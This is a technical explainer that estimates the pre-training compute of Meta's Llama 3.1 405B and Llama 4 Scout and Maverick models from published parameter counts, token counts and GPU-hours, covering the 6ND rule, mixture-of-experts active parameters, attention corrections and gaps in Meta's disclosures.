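# Training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models as a reference point for estimating frontier AI training runs

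## What has Meta disclosed, and how does that give training compute?

Llama is Meta's family of large language models. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and lets anyone download it. In April 2025 it released two downloadable successors, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. It also previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a far larger model that was still in training at the time and that Meta has not released.

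Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s means FLOP per second, a measure of speed. Researchers track training compute because it helps predict how capable a model will be. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that prediction error falls as a power law when compute grows together with model size and data. Regulators also track it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can be classified as posing systemic risk, and the European Commission (2025) has issued guidelines on how developers should estimate their training compute.

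Most developers of the largest models publish neither the size of the model nor the amount of training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found that training data and training compute were among the subjects they disclosed least about. Some companies now disclose less than before. AI21 Labs gave a training compute figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave none in 2025. Meta has published the model size and amount of training data for Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and nearly as much for Llama 4 Behemoth, so outsiders can roughly calculate the compute used to train them.

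### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, whose length is called the model's width, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by large tables of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper from Meta's Llama team, the 405B model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384.

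That model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. The Llama 4 models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers hold many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), says that Maverick alternates dense layers with expert layers. In each expert layer, every token goes to one shared expert and to one of 128 others. As a result, only 17 billion of Maverick's 400 billion parameters are active, meaning that they are used for any given token. Meta said it made the change because a mixture of experts turns out better than a dense model for the same amount of training compute.

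Llama 4 models also take images as input. They convert the images into tokens that run through the same layers as the text, so an image token counts for as many operations as a text token.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | July 2024 | April 2025 | April 2025 | April 2025 (preview) |
| Type | dense | 16 experts | 128 experts | 16 experts |
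| Total parameters | 405 billion | 109 billion | 400 billion | nearly 2 trillion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 17 billion | 17 billion | 288 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | about 40 trillion | about 22 trillion | data mixture of over 30 trillion |
| Chips | up to 16,384 H100s | H100s, number unknown | H100s, number unknown | 32K GPUs |
| Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 380 to 430 | no figure | no figure | 390 |
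| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 5.0 million | 2.38 million | no figure |
| Main gaps | length of the full run | chip count, speed, length of run | chip count, speed, length of run | tokens actually read, GPU-hours, length of run |

The GPU-hour figures (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) come from Meta's model cards, the data sheets that accompany a release. Microsoft reproduces them in its model catalogue entries *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B* and *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*.

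Behemoth's token count is the least well-supported entry in the table. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with almost the same title as Meta's announcement, treats the 30 trillion as a Behemoth figure and warns against confusing it with the counts for Scout and Maverick. Meta's own sentence is less specific. It follows one about Behemoth but refers to the "overall data mixture for training", which could mean the data for the whole family. In either case, the figure describes the size of the dataset. Behemoth may have processed more or fewer tokens than that, because training can repeat parts of the data or stop before using all of it.

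### The 6ND rule

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used per token and D is the number of training tokens. The rule goes back to Kaplan and colleagues. *CWM* (2025), a later paper on a Meta coding model, gives the same derivation in a few lines.

When a token passes through a layer, each parameter in the layer's tables multiplies one number from the list that represents the token, and the product is added to a running sum. This takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Nearly all the model's arithmetic has this form, so for a model with N parameters, the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2N FLOP per token.

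Training then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass needs two calculations for every table. One finds how the error would change if the table's parameters changed. The other finds how the error would change if the table's *inputs* changed, which is needed to continue the calculation in the layer below. Each calculation again takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4N operations per token. Adding the forward pass's 2N gives 6N per token, or 6ND over the whole run.

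For Llama 3.1 405B, 6N is 2.43 × 10¹² FLOP per token. Multiplying this by 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta reports in its paper.

The rule ignores some small corrections. Training updates the parameters once per batch, and a batch for the 405B model held 16 million tokens, so the update adds almost no compute per token. The first table in the model, which converts each of 128,000 possible tokens into its list of numbers, uses lookup rather than multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues left such tables out of N for this reason and because their curves came out cleaner. In the 405B model the table holds about 2.1 billion parameters, so including it overstates the total by half a percent.

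### Why only active parameters count

The derivation also shows that N should count only the active parameters in a mixture of experts. An expert that a token isn't routed to performs no multiplications for that token in the forward pass, and the backward pass has nothing to compute for it.

Headlines often give total parameters, so it is easy to use them by mistake instead of active parameters. This would inflate the compute estimate by a factor of 400/17, or about 24, for Maverick, a little over 6 for Scout, and about 7 for Behemoth. It would also reverse the order of the two smaller models. Scout took more compute than Maverick because it has the same number of active parameters and was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but using total parameters would make Maverick's compute appear to be twice Scout's.

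The correction for active parameters predates the current popularity of mixture-of-experts models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, compared the training compute of several models and included a column for the fraction of parameters active per token. The fraction was one half for T5, an earlier model with two halves that each handle different tokens. The European Commission's version of the formula uses the *total* number of parameters. The Commission says this formula is for dense models, and a reader who overlooks that condition will greatly overestimate Llama 4's training compute.

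### Counting from the chips

Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, in seconds, and the speed each one achieved. A published GPU-hours figure already combines the number of chips and the time. For instance, one chip running at 400 trillion FLOP/s performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

The achieved speed is the difficult term because it is far below the chip's theoretical peak. The H100's maker, NVIDIA, gives that peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. In a real run, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of the peak that goes into calculations the model requires.

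*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains unusually good data on chip utilization. On 8,192 chips, the 405B run reached 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip, a utilization of 43%. On 16,384 chips, it reached 400 trillion, or 41%, because Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens and each group of chips processed a smaller share of it. A later stage with much longer texts ran at 380 trillion, or 38%. For Behemoth, Meta reports 390 trillion in FP8, which is 39% of the BF16 peak but only 20% of the FP8 peak, so a utilization percentage means little unless one knows which format's peak it uses. The FLOP total avoids this problem, at least for regulatory purposes, because the Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision.

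Meta gives GPU-hours for Scout and Maverick but not how fast the GPUs ran, so one has to assume a utilization, and that assumption can be very wrong. In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes 50% utilization for an unnamed language model with a billion parameters and 370,000 H100 GPU-hours, and arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the 6ND rule, that much compute would mean training on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest count among the Commission's other examples. More likely, the chips ran far below 50% utilization, or the GPU-hours include work other than training that model.

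Even with a measured speed, the hardware route should usually give a somewhat higher figure, because GPU-hours can include unproductive time while 6ND counts only the passes the finished run needed. Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of the 405B run, and most came from failing hardware. It still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training, which suggests that lost time accounts for a gap of up to a tenth.

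### The attention correction

The 6ND rule leaves out one substantial piece of arithmetic because that arithmetic involves no parameters. In attention, the model compares each token with the earlier tokens in its context (the text it processes at once) and mixes in information from those that seem relevant. The amount of arithmetic this takes grows with the length of the context.

*CWM* derives it as follows. Take a context of S tokens and a model of width d. Comparing every token with every other means S² pairs, with a multiplication and an addition for each of d numbers, or 2S²d FLOP. Mixing the information costs another 2S²d. The backward pass is twice as expensive as the forward pass, as before, which brings the total for one layer to 12S²d. Each token looks only at the ones before it, so half of the pairs drop out and 6S²d remains. Dividing by S tokens and multiplying by L layers gives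 the correction:

extra FLOP per token ≈ 6 × L × d × S

The 405B model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At the 8,192-token context that Meta used for most of the run, it needs about 1.0 × 10¹¹ extra FLOP per token, or 4% on top of 6N. In the long-context stage, with 131,072 tokens, the same formula adds 67%. This is an upper bound, since Meta blocked attention between unrelated documents that shared a context.

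For a dense model of the standard shape, the correction as a fraction of 6N is S/(12d), so it is small whenever the width d is much greater than a twelfth of the context length S. Kaplan and colleagues state the condition this way. The Commission's guidelines misstate it by requiring the number of *parameters*, rather than the width, to exceed a twelfth of the context length. Any language model easily meets that test, so a developer who relied on it would never find a reason to add the correction.

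As a rough check, NVIDIA's benchmark instructions for the 405B model give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens. The 6N term alone gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶, and the attention correction raises it to 2.07 × 10¹⁶. Without halving the correction for backward-looking attention, the total is 2.16 × 10¹⁶, so NVIDIA seems to count all token pairs. The choice matters little for an estimate of total compute, but utilization calculated from NVIDIA's count is about 9% higher than utilization calculated from 6ND for the same run.

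Of the Llama 4 models, Scout needs the most care because Meta pre-trained it with a context of 256K tokens, 32 times the length used in the main stage of the Llama 3.1 405B run.

### What the count leaves out

The 6ND figure covers pre-training, the long stage in which the model learns to predict its data, but not post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Llama 3.1's post-training involved several rounds of training on example answers and on human preferences between answers. Llama 4 added a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts and learns from how well they score. Generating each token takes a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter, before any learning happens. Meta hasn't published token counts for any of this, so the formula can't be used to estimate post-training compute. Meta also doesn't say whether the Llama 4 token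 counts include "mid-training", a stage for long texts and other special skills.

The part of Llama 4 that converts images into tokens is missing as well. Meta trained this encoder separately, attached to a Llama model whose parameters it held fixed. The fixed model still has to run forwards, and the error signal has to travel back through it to reach the encoder, which should cost about 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. How many tokens that took is unknown. (The image and speech encoders in the Llama 3 paper are a different matter, because they were experiments and not part of the 405B model that Meta released.)

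Meta also trained many small models to choose the size of the 405B model, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP for each. A hundred runs at the top of that range would add less than 3% to the final total, so these experiments hardly affect it. Failed large runs could add much more, but Meta does not describe any.

Convention partly determines which of these count toward the total. For models that may pose systemic risk, the Commission counts post-training and the generation of private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments, evaluations and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, as Behemoth's were for Maverick. It accepts an error of 30% either way. The attention correction for the main stage of the 405B run is well within that margin, but nobody outside Meta can tell whether Llama 4's post-training is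 too.

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the December 2025 score sheet behind Meta's result in the index, gives the company credit on only two of nine questions about compute. Meta earned these for saying that it trained on its own clusters and for reporting emissions of 1,999 tons of CO₂ equivalent. It received no credit for total FLOP, compute including experiments, duration or hardware. The Stanford team judged all four on the same sentence, which gives 7.38 million H100 GPU-hours for Scout and Maverick together but no FLOP figure, calendar time or number of chips. Meta also received no credit for energy, water or how it divides compute among its teams, or on a separate question about cost.

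Some of those marks understate what readers can work out from Meta's disclosures. Meta failed the energy question because it stated watts per chip instead of watt-hours, but 7.38 million chip-hours at 700 watts is about 5,200 megawatt-hours. Readers can also calculate pre-training FLOP with the 6ND rule, but the compute question covers all stages of training, and they can't calculate that total from what Meta disclosed.

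Meta used to disclose more. Wan and colleagues report that it led the six companies present in all three editions of their index in 2023 and came last among them in 2025, after losing 29 points, about half its score, in a single year. The team rewrote many of its questions for 2025, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, although the questions on compute stayed largely the same. The difference also shows in the documents. Llama 3.1 came with a long technical paper that gives speeds, chip counts, interruptions and the budgets of the small test runs. For Llama 4 Maverick, the OSAI Index, a European database on the openness of AI models, lists no paper and only the code for running the model. Meta must have run experiments before Llama 4 too, but no published figure sets even an upper limit on the compute they used.

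## How much compute did Llama 3.1 405B take?

The 6ND rule gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training Llama 3.1 405B, which matches the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The match is only weak evidence that the estimate is right, because Meta probably used the same rule. Meta also describes 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP as its training budget, which it set before choosing the model's size. Meta published several figures that don't depend on the rule, and a proper check needs to use those.

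### Checking the two inputs

The parameter count is reliable because it can be calculated from the dimensions Meta lists for the tables in each layer. Each layer has 3.188 billion parameters, and all 126 layers together have 401.6 billion. Two equally large vocabulary tables, one that looks up incoming tokens and one that produces the prediction, add 4.2 billion. The total is 405.8 billion, so rounding it to 405 billion creates an error of only 0.2%.

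The token count is less clear. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports pre-training on 15.6 trillion tokens with a context of about 8,000 tokens, then on about 800 billion tokens with longer texts. It doesn't make clear whether the 15.6 trillion includes the 800 billion. If the two are separate, the total is 16.4 trillion tokens and the rule gives 3.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 5% more than with 15.6 trillion.

The training schedule gives a rough check on the figure of 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta planned to lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, over 1.2 million steps. It used batches of about 8 million tokens for nearly all of the first 2.87 trillion tokens and about 16 million after that, so the full schedule would have covered roughly 17 trillion tokens. Training on 15.6 trillion takes about 1.1 million steps, so Meta most likely moved on from the main stage before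 the schedule ended.

Meta also says it lowered the learning rate to zero over the final 40 million tokens. That would be fewer than three batches, so it is probably a typo for 40 billion. Even 40 billion tokens would be only 0.3% of the run.

### Adding attention

With a context of 8,192 tokens, attention adds at most 4% to the 6ND figure, or 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the whole run, which brings the total to 3.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) counts attention FLOP the same way for the 405B model. When the model processes a prompt of a million tokens, attention takes 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, five times as much as the calculations that use the model's parameters.

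Narrower models need a larger correction. *ForgeTrain* (2026) reports that attention makes up 18.8% of the FLOP for a model with half a billion parameters and a context of only 4,096 tokens. Document masks like Meta's reduce attention's share, because a context full of short documents needs far less arithmetic than the formula assumes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention at about 2% of pre-training FLOP for a recent model with the same kind of mask.

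Applying the upper bound of 67% to the 800 billion tokens of longer text adds another 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true figure must be lower, since Meta raised the context length in six stages and used the full 131,072-token context for only some of that text.

### The hardware check

At Meta's reported speed of 400 trillion FLOP/s each, 16,384 H100s perform 6.55 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Running continuously, they would take 67 days to reach 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 90% of the time was productive, the lowest share consistent with Meta's figures, the run would take 74 days.

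The model card for the Llama 3.1 family, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, confirms that the 405B model took 30.84 million GPU-hours. That would take 78 days on 16,384 chips. The real run took longer because Meta added chips in steps as training went on, as its engineers explain in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The number of chips doesn't affect a calculation from GPU-hours, though. Dividing 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP by 30.84 million hours gives an average of 341 trillion FLOP/s per chip, about 15% below the reported 400 trillion.

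The reported speed of 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip is believable. NVIDIA ran a short benchmark of the same model on 2,304 H100s and processed 466,527 tokens per second in BF16, which is 492 trillion FLOP/s per chip by the 6ND rule.

Part of the difference comes from the size of Meta's cluster. Meta split the model's layers into a pipeline of 16 stages on different chips. Each batch passes through in small portions, and the chips at the far end are idle until the first portion reaches them. When more chips share a batch of fixed size, each pipeline gets fewer portions and spends a larger share of the time idle. Based on figures from Chu and colleagues, idle time was about 5% of computing time in the 8,192-chip setup and 12% in the 16,384-chip setup.

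*MLSYSIM* (2026), a simulator of machine-learning hardware, includes the run as a test case. Its developers entered an efficiency of 42% by hand, so the simulator can't confirm Meta's speed. It does show that the shortest pipeline that fits in the chips' memory has 16 stages, the number Meta used.

### Why the average was lower

At a steady 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, the 6ND total would take 26.3 million GPU-hours. The model card lists 30.8 million, which is 4.5 million more. Interruptions can explain up to two-thirds of the difference.

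All the chips work in step, so one failure can force the whole job to restart. The 466 interruptions in 54 days averaged one every 2.8 hours. Meta planned 47 of them, for maintenance and changes of settings. Of the other 419, 268 (64%) came from the GPUs or their memory. (Meta reports 58.7%, but it also lists a category of 148 interruptions as 30.1% of the 419, when it is 35%.) Meta still used more than 90% of the time productively, so the average interruption must have taken less than 17 minutes. Hot afternoons also changed the training speed by 1% to 2%, because the chips slow down when they get warm.

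If interruptions took a tenth of the GPU-hours, about 1.4 million are still unexplained. The most likely reason is that Meta's speed figure counts more arithmetic than 6ND does. Meta cites the definition of utilization in Google's PaLM paper. That definition includes attention and, like NVIDIA's count, covers all pairs of tokens. With attention counted that way, the run comes to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and needs 28.5 million GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOP/s. That is 92% of the figure on the model card, which is consistent with Meta's statement about productive time.

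Meta doesn't confirm that the 380 trillion FLOP/s it reports for long-context training includes attention, but the figure suggests that it does. If attention were left out, the chips could have been doing up to 634 trillion FLOP/s, or 64% of their peak, well above NVIDIA's benchmark. Document masks weaken this inference because they let the chips skip some of the attention computation. The GPU-hours may also cover more than pre-training, since the model card defines them as the total GPU time for training each model and doesn't say whether that includes fine-tuning.

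An estimate from GPU-hours alone could be far off, as the other two models on the card show. Both were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The 70B model's 7.0 million GPU-hours imply an average of 250 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, while the 8B model's 1.46 million imply only 137 trillion. Assuming 400 trillion for the 8B model would overestimate its compute almost threefold.

Utilization also depends on how developers split a model across chips. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reports utilization from 47% to 62% for the same 30-billion-parameter model on the same 64 chips, depending on the layout. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% as the typical range for large runs. Because utilization is uncertain, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

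### How Meta chose the size

Meta chose 405 billion parameters by extrapolating from much smaller models. A fixed compute budget can pay for a large model trained on few tokens or a small model trained on many, and prediction error is lowest somewhere in between. To find that point, Meta took a series of budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and trained several models of different sizes at each one. The models ranged from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. For each budget, Meta fitted a parabola to the errors and took its lowest point as the best mix of size and data. It then fitted a power law through the lowest points:

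best number of training tokens = A × C^α

Here C is the compute budget, and Meta gives α as 0.53 and A as 0.29. Meta extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the largest budget it tested, and arrived at a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens.

This is a long way to extrapolate, but finding the exact ideal size didn't matter much. The parabolas became flatter as the budget grew, so a large model slightly off the ideal size performs almost as well. Meta also used the small runs, together with its older Llama 2 models, to forecast the 405B model's score on the ARC Challenge benchmark, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

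Chu and colleagues report that the design originally had 128 layers. Meta removed one from the first pipeline stage and one from the last because those stages also handle the vocabulary tables. With the two extra layers, the model would have had about 412 billion parameters.

Meta's published numbers for this experiment are slightly inconsistent. By the 6ND rule, training a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens takes 3.99 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 5% over the budget. Attention can't explain the excess, since including it would make the total larger. Adding 800 billion long-context tokens to the 15.6 trillion produces an excess of the same size, but that may be a coincidence.

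The printed power law is further off, giving 10.5 trillion tokens at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 16.55 trillion. Ordinary rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even the largest values that round to 0.53 and 0.29 give only 14.3 trillion. An exponent of 0.538 would give the right answer, so Meta may have dropped the third digit instead of rounding.

Such a small change matters because C is so large. Raising the exponent by 0.01 multiplies the result by C^0.01, which is 1.8 at this budget. The printed fit therefore isn't reliable enough to work out the best size for another large model. Meta also doesn't say whether the compute budgets of its small runs included attention. This could change the exponent, because attention takes a larger share of the FLOP in small models.

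These discrepancies suggest that Meta's round numbers can be off by about 5%. They don't change the estimate for the 405B model, which depends on the size and data that Meta actually used.

### How far to trust the figure

| What the calculation includes | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6ND with 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.79 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, plus attention at a context of 8,192 | 3.95 × 10²⁵ |
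| 6ND with 800 billion additional long-context tokens | 3.99 × 10²⁵ |
| 30.84 million GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOP/s, 90% of them productive | 4.00 × 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA's FLOP count per sequence, applied to 15.6 trillion tokens | 4.13 × 10²⁵ |
| 16.4 trillion tokens, with attention at its upper limit in both stages | 4.27 × 10²⁵ |

NVIDIA's count is about 1% too high even on its own terms, because its formula uses 16 for an attention setting that is 8 in Meta's architecture. (The setting is the number of key-value heads, which determines the size of two of the tables in each layer.)

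A reasonable range for pre-training is 3.8 to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of that spread comes from differences in what is counted and from the unclear status of the 800 billion tokens. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ figure is better for comparisons with other models, since most published estimates also use 6ND and leave out attention.

Post-training probably adds little compute. Meta doesn't give a token total, but the model card mentions over 25 million synthetic examples, and the fine-tuning examples in Meta's paper average 846 tokens. One pass over 25 million examples of that length would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.1% of pre-training. Repeating it in each of Meta's six rounds of post-training would still add less than 1%. This estimate excludes the compute Meta used to generate the examples and choose among candidate answers, which could be larger.

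Outsiders can check the figures for the 405B more thoroughly than those for any other model of its size. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and it rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. Two of the nine were for models larger than the 405B. Epoch AI estimated the compute for xAI's Grok-3 from training time, hardware and public statements, and it called its estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth preliminary.

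Even the most certain estimates in Epoch AI's database can be off by a factor of three in either direction. Meta's data narrow the uncertainty for the 405B model to little more than 10%, which makes it a useful reference for calibrating estimates of closed models.

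## How much compute did Llama 4 Scout and Maverick take?

Scout and Maverick each use 17 billion parameters per token, so by the 6ND rule both need 1.02 × 10¹¹ FLOP for every token of training. Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Maverick on about 22 trillion, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* used the same inputs for Maverick and rounded the result to 2 × 10²⁴.

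Scout therefore took nearly twice as much compute as Maverick, although Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters. Maverick still scores higher on nearly all of Meta's benchmarks. Meta also trained it on Behemoth's outputs, and neither figure includes the compute used to train Behemoth.

Scout took about 11% as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, and Maverick took about 6%. Even Llama 3.1 70B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took more than either Scout or Maverick, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same rule.

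### Rebuilding the 17 billion

Both estimates depend on Meta's rounded figure of 17 billion active parameters. Hugging Face's *Llama4* documentation page lists the dimensions needed to check that figure. Its default settings describe a model like Scout, with 48 layers and a width of 5,120.

Each layer starts with attention, which uses four tables of parameters. Two measure 5,120 by 5,120, and the other two are smaller, at 5,120 by 1,024, because groups of five attention heads share the same keys and values. Together, the four tables hold 62.9 million parameters.

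According to PyTorch's *MetaShuffling*, an article on running Llama 4 efficiently, each expert consists of three tables. Each table measures 5,120 by 8,192, so one expert holds 125.8 million parameters. A token passes through the shared expert and one routed expert, which together hold 251.7 million parameters per layer.

Maverick has experts in only half its layers. The other half have a dense block that is 16,384 wide, twice the width of an expert, so it holds as many parameters as two experts. This is why Scout and Maverick have the same active parameter count despite their different layouts.

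| Active parameters (billions) | Scout | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 48 layers | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Shared expert and one routed expert | 12.08 (48 layers) | 6.04 (24 layers) |
| Dense blocks | none | 6.04 (24 layers) |
| Input and output vocabulary tables | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| **Total** | **17.17** | **17.17** |

The small table that chooses an expert for each token adds less than 0.1%.

The same dimensions also reproduce the total parameter counts. Counting all the experts gives 107.8 billion for Scout and 400.7 billion for Maverick. Hugging Face lists 109 and 402 billion, each a little over a billion higher, probably because the rebuilt totals leave out the image encoder.

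This check matters most for Maverick, because the default settings describe Scout and we have to assume that Maverick's experts are the same size. Maverick has eight times as many experts per layer as Scout in half as many layers, so experts of equal size would account for its having about four times the total parameters. Smaller experts would also have put its active parameter count below 17 billion. Wolfe's newsletter article *Llama 4* argues that Maverick's experts must be smaller because it has many times more experts than Scout but only about four times the total parameters, but this argument leaves out the difference in layers.

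The count would also be too high if some tokens skipped their expert, as can happen in mixture-of-experts models that limit how many tokens an expert can take in one batch. PyTorch describes Llama 4's routing as "dropless", meaning that every token gets its expert.

### Vocabulary tables and images

The two vocabulary tables make up 12% of the active parameters, compared with 1% in the 405B model, because Llama 4 has a larger vocabulary (202,048 tokens) and far fewer other active parameters.

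The calculation should leave out only the input table, which the model uses for lookup. This lowers N to 16.1 billion and the totals to 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout and 2.1 × 10²⁴ for Maverick, about 5% below the headline figures. The output table should stay in because the model multiplies by all of it to score every possible next token. Leaving out both tables would lower the totals to 3.6 × 10²⁴ for Scout and 2.0 × 10²⁴ for Maverick.

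Images add to the total because the encoder that turns them into tokens isn't part of the 17 billion active parameters and has to run whenever an image appears in the training data. The encoder has about a billion parameters, and four patches of the picture are merged into each token, so a forward pass takes roughly 8 × 10⁹ FLOP per image token. That is 8% of the compute the main model needs to train on the same token. Text tokens don't use the encoder, so it adds less than 8% to the whole run. The exact figure depends on what share of the tokens were images, which Meta hasn't said.

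### The GPU-hour check

Microsoft's copy of the model card lists 5.0 million pre-training GPU-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. Dividing the 6ND totals by those hours gives an average of 227 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for Scout and 262 trillion for Maverick.

These speeds are plausible, since they are close to the 250 trillion that the same division gave for Llama 3.1 70B. *The Llama 4 Herd*, the independent survey, reports a simpler "coarse sanity check" that gives 8 to 9 million tokens per GPU-hour. The 405B model processed about half a million per GPU-hour. Scout needs a twenty-fourth as much arithmetic per token as the 405B model but processed 16 times as many tokens per GPU-hour, so each of its GPUs did about a third less useful arithmetic per hour.

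Some slowdown is normal for a mixture of experts. When the experts sit on different chips, each token has to travel to the chip that holds its expert, and the result has to travel back. The number of tokens each expert receives also changes from batch to batch. According to a PyTorch article, this leads either to many small, inefficient multiplications or to padding that wastes computation. The article is about running the finished model, but training involves the same exchange and repeats it in the backward pass.

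Maverick's GPU hours also fit the model card's figure of 22 trillion training tokens much better than 40 trillion. Hugging Face's documentation says both models trained on "up to 40 trillion tokens", which a reader could easily take as Maverick's own figure. If Maverick had trained on 40 trillion tokens, its chips would have needed to average 476 trillion FLOP/s, more than twice Scout's speed.

The number format is less certain. Meta says it used FP8 for efficient training but gives a measured speed only for Behemoth. Scout's average speed was 11% of the chip's peak if it trained in FP8, or 23% if it trained in BF16.

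The GPU-hours also give an upper limit on compute, assuming a speed the chips are unlikely to have exceeded. Behemoth's 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU is the only speed Meta has published for Llama 4. Scout and Maverick probably ran slower, because Behemoth has much larger weight matrices, which usually keep chips busier. At Behemoth's speed throughout, the upper limits are 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Scout and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for Maverick. If interruptions took a tenth of the time, as they may have in the 405B run, the limits fall to 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.0 × 10²⁴.

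These limits depend on a guess about the chips' speed, which could in principle have been higher. But even at the full theoretical FP8 peak for every GPU-hour listed on the model card, Scout would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Maverick 1.7 × 10²⁵, both less than Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10²⁵.

On 16,384 chips, the most that Meta used for the 405B model, training would have taken 13 days for Scout and 6 for Maverick.

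### Scout's long context

The largest uncertainty for Scout is the compute used by attention, which the 6ND rule leaves out. At the 256K context that Meta reports, attention in a model as narrow as Scout could take as much compute as everything the rule covers.

The compute used for attention depends on how many layers attend to the whole context. Hugging Face's launch post, *Welcome Llama 4 Maverick & Scout on Hugging Face* (2025), explains that only one layer in four does. The other three divide the text into blocks of 8,192 tokens, and each token attends only to earlier tokens in its own block. The settings in the documentation match this, and vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, gives the same one-to-three ratio.

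Scout therefore has 12 layers with full attention and 36 with block attention. The correction used for the 405B model, 6 × L × d × S, has to be worked out separately for each group. Taking 256K as 262,144 tokens:

full layers: 6 × 12 × 5,120 × 262,144 ≈ 9.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

block layers: 6 × 36 × 5,120 × 8,192 ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

Attention adds 1.06 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, slightly more than the 1.02 × 10¹¹ that 6N gives. Training on a token at the full 256K context therefore takes about twice the compute of the 6N estimate. If all 48 layers used full attention, it would take nearly five times the estimate.

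Maverick has the same width and number of layers as Scout, so the correction per token is the same. The table shows how much compute each run would have taken if all its tokens had the given context length, and how fast the chips would have needed to run to finish in the hours listed on the model card.

| Context length (tokens) | Attention as a share of 6N | Scout total (FLOP) | Scout speed needed (trillion FLOP/s) | Maverick total (FLOP) | Maverick speed needed (trillion FLOP/s) |
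|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 12% | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 254 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 293 |
| 32,768 | 21% | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 274 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 316 |
| 131,072 | 56% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 354 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 409 |
| 262,144 | 104% | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 462 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 533 |

Scout's advertised context window of 10 million tokens is the wrong value for the formula. Meta attributes that figure partly to the model's ability to handle texts longer than those it trained on, and gives 256K as the context length for post-training as well.

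Meta hasn't disclosed what share of Scout's training tokens were processed at a 256K context length. It says Scout "is both pre-trained and post-trained with a 256K context length", which could describe the whole run or only its last stage. Meta's earlier practice suggests the last stage, since the 405B run used long contexts only at the end, for about 5% of the tokens. If Scout used the same share, with the rest at 8K, its training would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

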